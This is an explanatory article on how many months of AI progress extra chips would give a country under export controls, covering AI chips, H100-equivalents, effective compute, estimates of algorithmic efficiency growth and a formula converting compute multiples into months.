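# How many months of AI progress extra chips would buy a compute-restricted country

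## AI chips, computing power and the question being asked

Export controls on AI chips limit the computing power, or compute, that a country can use to build and run artificial intelligence. A government considering relaxing these controls has to judge what the additional chips would do for the country that receives them. A convenient measure is how many months sooner the chips would let that country reach a given level of AI capability. The best-known case is the sale to China of two chips from the American company Nvidia, the H20 and the H200. Any estimate in months depends on how fast the chips calculate, what developers do with them, and how one measures the capability of the resulting models.

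### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing many simple calculations at once. Training or running an AI model mostly means multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and this work divides easily among thousands of small arithmetic units. Graphics processors already had such units for drawing images, so they suit AI better than an ordinary computer's central processor. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the specialised circuits that Nvidia added in 2017. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, doing 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock.

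Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the world's supply. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity.

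The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or nearly two quadrillion operations a second, when it works with 8-bit numbers.

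A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and using fewer bits makes the number less precise. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so the same H100 does about 990 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Developers have learned to use less precise numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room for them to shrink further, so future chips cannot repeat this gain.

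A chip also can't reach its full arithmetic speed if numbers arrive too slowly from the memory next to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can pass between the two. Where bandwidth is the tighter limit, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time. This has become more of a problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

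### Counting chips

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The usual method, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), is to divide a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s. An H200 counts as 1.00 H100e, Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, as 0.66.

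This conversion leaves out memory, so two chips with equal arithmetic speed count the same even if one has much faster memory, which is seriously misleading for some work. In Epoch AI's *AI chips* dataset, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore a fair first measure of a fleet's capacity to train models, but a poorer measure of its capacity to run them.

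A country or company's chip stock is all the chips it can use at a given time, while its yearly flow is the chips it acquires in a year. The two are easy to confuse when fleets grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the stock of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. The net flow in 2025 was therefore about 1.36 million, three and a half times the stock at the start of the year. An extra 400,000 H100e would have roughly doubled OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 but raised it by less than a quarter at the end of 2025. The relative size of a shipment thus depends on the date and on whether it is compared with the stock or the flow. Epoch AI also finds that the flow is growing, with the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

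These figures count use rather than ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The distinction also matters for a restricted country, because its developers can rent chips in data centres abroad.

### Training, inference and experiments

Developers use a fleet of chips for training, inference and experiments. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Inference means running a trained model, whether to serve users, to reason for longer or to generate data for further training. Experiments are trial runs, mostly smaller, that researchers use to test a method before committing a large share of the fleet to it.

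The final training run of a famous model gets the most attention but uses a surprisingly small part of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024 a higher share went to research and training, and most of that went to experiments rather than final runs. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI news publication Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas considers experiments essential before a long and costly run, because a large run with a flawed method wastes the money.

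The step from a number of chips to the size of a training run is a multiplication. Take 100,000 H200s, working with 16-bit numbers at about 990 teraFLOP/s each (roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second), for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Chips never reach their peak speed over a whole run, because they lose time to memory, to communication with other chips and to breakdowns. Assume that they achieve 40% of it:

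100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the answer would be twice as large. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest cluster reached this size in September 2024, when the Colossus 1 data centre of Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) reached 100,000 H100e. The size of the largest cluster has doubled about every seven months since. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) contains a similar calculation for the largest site of late 2025, also at 16-bit precision. The figure in its title is the number of runs per month, based on the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023.

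Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The 100,000 H200s would need 146 days to match that. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the figure in September 2025, and in July 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. There may be larger ones, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch marks its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative. If the trend of roughly fivefold growth a year since 2020 had continued, the largest run by mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it may not have continued, given how much compute developers have moved into experiments.

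The 100,000 chips in the example are only 6% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, so a country with a far smaller stock than the United States could still assemble enough for one very large run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues on these grounds that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the leading American runs, not how many chips each country has in total. Harithas thinks China probably can for now, but that this will become much harder if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030.

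This point is a good one about final training runs but a weaker one about AI development as a whole. If experiments take most of the research compute, a laboratory with barely enough compute for the final run will have tried far fewer methods before it starts. Methods matter a lot. Transformer notes that assessments did not place Grok 4 markedly above smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. It therefore makes sense to consider all of a country's usable compute and adjust it for the quality of the algorithms, which gives a quantity called effective compute.

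### Why the United States restricts chips to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Earlier measures covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies. The government tightened the rules in 2023 and has changed them several times since, including for the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The controls are part of national security policy, and their main target is AI rather than semiconductors themselves. According to CSIS, Washington wants to slow China's progress towards advanced AI by limiting the compute that such systems require, while using subsidies at home and partnerships abroad to increase America's own supply.

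Chips are easier to restrict than algorithms because they are physical goods that depend on a few suppliers. Besides TSMC, Epoch AI lists three makers of high-bandwidth memory and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, that builds the most advanced lithography machines. The United States and several allies also control exports of that equipment, which makes it harder for China to replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

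According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The controls may not explain the whole gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would presumably buy fewer chips even in an open market.

### The question

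Suppose a restricted country's usable compute rises by a given factor, say because a change in export rules lets in a large shipment of chips. How much sooner does the country reach each capability level?

Usable compute here means all the chips that the country's developers can use, whether legally imported, made domestically, rented abroad or smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. If the country would reach some level of capability on date T₀ without the shipment and on date T₁ with it, the shipment's gain at that level is T₀ − T₁, in months. The gain can differ between levels because new chips take time to install and the country's stock would have grown anyway.

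The comparison is between two possible futures of the same country. Whether that country overtakes the leader is a separate question that depends on how far behind it starts and how fast the leader moves. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If nothing changed on the American side, a shipment worth three months would cut a seven-month lag to four, and the United States would still lead. Harithas asks whether at least one Chinese laboratory can match the American ones, which is a question about catching up. Someone could answer "no" and still believe that a shipment is worth many months.

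A country that used every new chip to serve existing models to more customers might earn a good deal of money without directly reaching the next capability level any sooner. OpenAI's even split between inference and research suggests that economic use makes up a substantial part of the demand for chips. An estimate in months of AI progress therefore leaves out much of what a buyer would be paying for.

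### A yardstick for capability

To say that a country reaches a level of AI capability sooner, we need a way to measure capability. Ordinary benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI observes that they tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models approach full marks and the test no longer distinguishes between them. It therefore created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model can be estimated together. Good results on hard benchmarks then count for more.

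Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch introduced the index, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

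The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes the scores exaggerate general ability. If developers in one country did this more than those in another, the measured lag between the two countries would be wrong. A model that excels in a single field may score low. Epoch also recalculates all the scores together as new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

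Epoch AI estimates that the best score in the world has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer; models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the change of pace in April 2024 and estimated gains of about 15 points a year after it and 8 before. At 14 points a year, the best score rises about 1.2 points a month, so a gain of 3.5 points corresponds to three months of frontier progress.

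Individual scores are too uncertain to convert exactly into months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5 with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of progress at the recent pace. A difference of one or two months between two models is therefore well within the error. Trends across many models are more reliable, though they still depend on which benchmarks the index includes.

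## Effective compute and how it is measured

A developer can reach a higher capability by performing more operations or by getting more out of each one. Effective compute combines the two:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, counted in FLOP for one training run or in chips for a fleet. A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a unit of compute, relative to a reference year or developer. The reference has A = 1 by definition, so only ratios between values of A are meaningful. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency also includes improvements in training data and training techniques.

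Take again the run of 100,000 H200s for 100 days, which comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and set A = 1 for the methods of the day. Suppose researchers then find methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. A rises to 3, and the same run yields

3.4 × 10²⁶ × 3 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁷

A developer who kept the old methods but tripled the run to 300,000 chips would get

(3 × 3.4 × 10²⁶) × 1 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁷

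On this measure, the two developers should end up with equally capable models. The one with better methods could also reach the original capability with about 33,000 chips. Better methods therefore weaken export controls by reducing the number of chips needed for any given capability.

The growth rates multiply in the same way. If the largest training run grows fivefold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, so it matters a great deal where they come from.

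### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can observe A directly. The usual approach is to fix a capability level and track the least compute that any developer has needed to reach it. If that minimum was C₀ at the start and C₁ after t years, then

A₁ / A₀ = C₀ / C₁, and growth per year = (C₀ / C₁)^(1/t)

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute was needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition. They used the level set by AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year.

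Unpublished compute figures and quickly saturating benchmarks make language models harder to track. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by how well each model predicted the text of Wikipedia articles and another standard collection. In the scaling law they started from, the prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), N, and more training data, D. They then let every parameter and every piece of data count for more as the years passed:

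N_eff = N × e^(α(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is the reference year, and α and β are rates of improvement estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at a rate of α + β. The estimated doubling time for this growth was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three.

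Their trend, extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that train the model to follow instructions or reason at length.

A broader measure of capability became available with the method behind the ECI, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They related a model's capability score to its training compute F:

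capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given multiplication of compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To match a year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

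The sixfold figure depends heavily on those twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies fourfold growth a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about 20-fold. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Across the families, the implied growth ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, so the data barely rule out the possibility that methods did not improve at all.

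*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returns to the direct approach with models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis, Scher fitted a line through the models that set a new low in training compute, to estimate how much the compute needed to reach that level fell each year. The median estimate is 16-fold, and a mean with subjective weights is about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

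Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they included only open models, to control for competition between sellers, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate, but it measures the efficiency of running models, whereas the 2024 estimate concerns training them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considers the agreement a coincidence. He thinks the fall in running costs comes mainly from small models that developers train on the outputs of ever better large ones.

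All of these estimates rely on models that companies happened to build. Patel and Han (2026) instead ran an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models with combinations of the two. Efficiency grew only 1.57-fold a year.

| Estimate | Evidence | What it measures | Growth per year |
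|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining, judged by text prediction | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks, three LLaMA families | Training of leading models | About 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025 | Reaching a known level, post-training included | 16–60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of running benchmarks | Running models | About 3× |
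| Patel and Han | New small models, methods of 2019–2025 | Pretraining with public methods | 1.57× |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, the first author of both papers by Ho and colleagues, includes an estimate that the early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from about ten times as much training compute. Scher's data include this change, but the 2024 estimate does not. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold a year, which alone would raise a rate of 5 to 16. Developers may be able to make this gain only once. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

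Better data explain another part. In Patel and Han's experiment, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Both changes together cut it about 15-fold, well short of the product of the two, 44-fold. The experiment probably understates progress at the frontier, since its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP and some improvements only help with larger models or longer texts. It also left out new human-written and AI-generated data. On the other hand, careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

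Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can look like a large efficiency gain. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The gain is more than thirtyfold if only the student's compute is counted, but this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to be distilled, while Scher's includes them. Including them makes sense for a developer with access to a stronger model's outputs, but would be misleading for a developer without that access or one trying to surpass every existing model.

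Developers tune models to well-known benchmarks, which probably makes all the benchmark-based estimates somewhat high. The size of this effect is a guess. Ho makes only a small allowance for it, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

The largest difference between the estimates may be what they measure. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Efficiency at the frontier is how much further the leading developer can get with a given amount of compute. Catching up should be easier because the follower knows that the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can sometimes learn from the leader's model.

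The effect of chip controls depends heavily on the rate of progress. Suppose a new capability first takes 100,000 H200s running for 100 days. A year later, the same 100-day run would need about 33,000 chips if progress were threefold a year, about 6,000 if it were 16-fold, and fewer than 2,000, which smugglers could supply, if it were 60-fold.

Catch-up rates as high as 60 are somewhat suspect, however, because they depend on how much compute the first developer wasted. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and, by Epoch AI's estimates, about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. A far more likely explanation is that xAI had used a lot of compute. One of the capability levels in Scher's data gives a rate of 30,000-fold because it has too few models, which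 is a good reason to prefer the median to the mean.

Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

### The objection to a single number

DeepSeek-V3, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years after GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone account for such a gain, since the two designs have a great deal in common.

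Critics trace the problem to the formula E = C × A, which assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. They argue that some of the most important improvements save a larger proportion in larger runs. Because runs have been getting larger, part of the growth in A that researchers have recorded would be a result of growth in C.

There is direct evidence that some compute savings grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better level, which took larger runs. Most of the later refinements they tested cut compute by about the same proportion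 at every scale, and each cut it by less than half.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also distinguish compute-dependent from compute-independent innovations. In their tests on small models, the compute-independent ones together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and matched the older methods only as the models grew. Sanderson and colleagues infer that hardware controls can slow a country down but can't stop the progress that comes from compute-independent innovations.

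Growth in compute can be mistaken for better methods. Byrnes imagines that the Transformer beat the LSTM by some factor in 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, while researchers invented nothing in between and only built bigger Transformers. A statistical model that attributes progress to the passing of time would still show a tenfold gain in methods, or about 1.4-fold a year.

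Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate. At small scales, they could explain less than 100-fold of it. When they extrapolated to the typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they could explain 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the switch to the Transformer and a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales.

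The measured rate also depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger Transformers in which only part of the network is active for each word, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. It doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the compute saving over them stays at about twofold as the models get larger.

This is a serious objection to long extrapolations of A, but the evidence for it has gaps. Ho points out that the runs behind it used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the results for large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The account also ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. According to Ho, capabilities rose over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which bigger runs of old designs can't explain but better data probably can. The older data are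 also inconclusive. Ho and colleagues tried models in which the returns to size and data changed over time, and these predicted the held-out results about as well as the simpler model did.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the case against the multiplication as conclusive, which is too strong given how far the experiments extrapolate. Its extreme alternative is still useful. In that model, better algorithms raise capability in proportion only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, they add nothing until compute increases. If a restricted country were in this position, its researchers would have good methods they lacked the compute to use, and extra chips would be worth more than E = C × A implies.

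Byrnes also doubts an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about fourfold a year. Over the seven years Amodei had worked on such models, that would make more than 16,000-fold, which Byrnes does not find credible. He suspects that some improvements are counted in both C and A. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, someone could call that a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who calculates C from the number of chips at a constant 60% has already counted it.

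Byrnes guesses that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data. He checks this against nanochat, a recent project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that the 600-fold difference comes from cheaper hardware (sixfold), better learning algorithms (fivefold), software tuning (2.5-fold) and data (eightfold). He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, and he says he has never trained such a model. The breakdown shows that modest algorithmic gains are compatible with a large fall in cost, but it can't establish that the gains were modest.

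A single A also assumes that the gain is the same on every task. In Patel and Han's tests, training on the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on an older collection of ordinary web pages. But their benchmark consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in plain English, and a programming test might well have reversed the order. Leading models also differ by task. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on an index of mathematics but 164 on one of software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Each developer in effect has one A for mathematics and another for programming, and an overall index averages them.

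Developers also differ in A at any given date, although the 2024 model assumed they all had the same value. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimated growth in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating.

### What survives

For a shipment of chips at a single date, most of these problems drop out. A country's developers have some set of methods on the day the chips arrive. If the chips don't change those methods, effective compute rises by

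E₁ / E₀ = (C₁ × A) / (C₀ × A) = C₁ / C₀

and A cancels. It makes no difference whether efficiency has grown a hundredfold or 22,000-fold since 2012. Scale-dependent methods could push the gain somewhat above this ratio, but over a doubling or tripling of compute the correction should be far smaller than over the many orders of magnitude in the historical comparison.

The growth rate of A doesn't cancel, because it helps determine how quickly the country would have progressed without the shipment, and so how many months the chips save. Byrnes and Gundlach et al. dispute the causes of past growth, but they don't deny that known capabilities take less and less compute to reach. Even the small experiment with public methods found growth of 1.57-fold a year.

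The causes matter because a restricted country can't benefit equally from all of them. It can download a better public dataset, but distillation requires access to a stronger model. An improvement that helps only in very large runs requires the chips for those runs. A rate measured on the world's best-equipped developers may therefore be too high for a country with far less compute. Threefold a year is a reasonable low value for a calculation, and 20-fold is a reasonable high value for catching up, though Ho and Scher's intervals extend well beyond both.

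## Turning extra compute into months of progress

An infusion of chips multiplies a country's effective compute by some factor k. To express k in months, we compare it with how quickly effective compute would have grown anyway. Suppose it grows by a factor G a year, starting from E₀. After t years it is E₀ × G^t without the infusion and k × E₀ × G^t with it. A capability that the country reaches at T₀ without the infusion and at T₁ with it takes the same effective compute in both cases:

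k × E₀ × G^(T₁) = E₀ × G^(T₀)

E₀ cancels, leaving G^(T₀ − T₁) = k. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

months gained = 12 × ln k / ln G

The base case assumes that compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, in line with common estimates of past growth at the frontier. Then G = 15, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth 12 × 2.303 / 2.708, or about 10 months.

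Because progress depends on the logarithm of compute, every doubling adds 3.1 months, whether a country goes from 100,000 chips to 200,000 or from one million to two million. A country with one million chips gains less than two weeks from 100,000 more. Gaining one month takes about 25% more compute.

Faster growth makes the same chips worth fewer months, since the country would soon have reached the capability without them:

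| Yearly growth | G | Twice the compute | Three times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, efficiency left out | 5 | 5.2 months | 8.2 months | 17.2 months |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 1.57× | 7.9 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 3× (base case) | 15 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 6× | 30 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 20× | 100 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 |

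There is a good case for using the catch-up rate of 20x for a trailing country, which gives 6 months of progress rather than 10. The highest estimate, 60x, gives less than 5 months. The base case may therefore overstate what extra chips are worth.

### Is fivefold compute growth still right?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for the trend since 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts growth at 4.2x a year since 2018. These differences have little effect on the conversion to months. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a tenfold increase in compute is worth 11.1 months of progress at 4x and 9.6 months at 6x.

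However, a trend that starts in 2020 may not hold in 2026. Developers publish little about their recent training runs, so the size of their whole chip fleets is better evidence. OpenAI's chip stock grew 4.5-fold during 2025, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep expanding faster than the world total through 2026 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*).

Leading AI companies can't increase their training compute fivefold a year indefinitely. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so once these companies use most of the world's supply, their own growth has to fall towards that rate. Developers have also increased training compute by making runs longer, by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around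 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would become about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold increase in compute would be worth 11.6 months of progress. At 2.5-fold growth, it would be worth 13.7 months. Fivefold growth is a reasonable assumption for 2026 but probably too high for the end of the decade.

### Where the new chips go

In the conversion, k is a multiple of the compute used to produce better models. A multiple of the country's whole chip stock can be used instead only if the country divides the new chips among training, experiments and inference in the same proportions as the old ones.

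Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and, like OpenAI in 2025, uses half for inference and half for research and training. Extra chips then double its stock to 200. If it keeps the same split, research compute also doubles, and the country gains 3.1 months of progress. If it uses all the new chips for research, research compute rises from 50 to 150 and the gain is 4.9 months. If it uses them all for inference, research compute doesn't change and there is no direct gain.

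RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats this last use as more important. It argues that focusing on whether China can match individual American models is a mistake, and describes the American compute advantage as ten times more "AI workers".

### Better methods from more experiments

The base case also assumes that the infusion leaves the country's algorithmic efficiency unchanged. But researchers find better methods partly through experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

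dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

X is the compute for experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A eventually equals λ/β times that rate. A lasting k-fold increase in all research compute eventually also multiplies A by k^(λ/β), so effective compute rises by a factor of k^(1 + λ/β).

In the base case, efficiency grows threefold while compute grows fivefold, so λ/β would be ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68. Ten times the compute would eventually make the country's methods 4.8 times as efficient and its effective compute 48 times as large. At G = 15, that is worth 17 months. Dividing by compute growth alone gives exactly the same answer, because the factor 1 + λ/β appears in both the gain and the growth rate and cancels:

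months gained = 12 × ln k / ln(yearly growth in compute)

The argument for the longer figure holds only if compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable, and in an appendix they add human researchers to the model. With the values they cite for OpenAI, which give labour about two-thirds of the weight, ten times as many chips and the same staff would roughly double efficiency. The gain would be about 13 months.

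The estimate also depends on where a country gets its methods. If it copies them from abroad, it gets them with or without the new chips, which favours the 10-month figure. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also favours that figure. It compiles known innovations, counts how many would have been discoverable under various compute limits, and concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, since the hardware there is probably sufficient. But those limits apply to the size of a run, whereas a shortage of chips also reduces how many ideas researchers can try. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, argues instead that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

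Extra chips could even make a country's methods less efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that scarcity pushes developers to be efficient and to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. If a country doubled its compute but became 10% less efficient than it would have been, its effective compute would rise 1.8-fold and the gain would fall from 3.1 months to 2.6. This effect seems smaller than the benefit of running more experiments, so changes in efficiency probably make extra chips more valuable on balance.

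### Checking the conversion against capability scores

Epoch AI's estimate of 15 ECI points a year since 2024 allows us to express the gain in capability. If effective compute grows 15-fold over the same year, a tenfold increase is worth

15 × 10.2 / 12 ≈ 13 points

This is about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5's score of 150 and the 166 that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the more recent estimate of 14 points a year, the tenfold increase corresponds to 12 points.

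The calculation only changes the units, so it can't confirm the 10 months. It does show what the estimate assumes about returns, which is that a model trained with the same methods and ten times the compute would score about 13 points higher. If capability depends only on effective compute, diminishing returns don't change the number of months, because they slow progress at the frontier and reduce the gain from the extra chips equally. The number changes if a tenfold increase in physical compute adds less capability than a tenfold improvement in methods.

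Families of models that share their methods but differ in size allow a rough test of the effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues compared training compute with METR's time horizon in two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Within a family, a 1% increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. The frontier horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so a 2.8-fold increase represents 10.6 months of progress at that rate.

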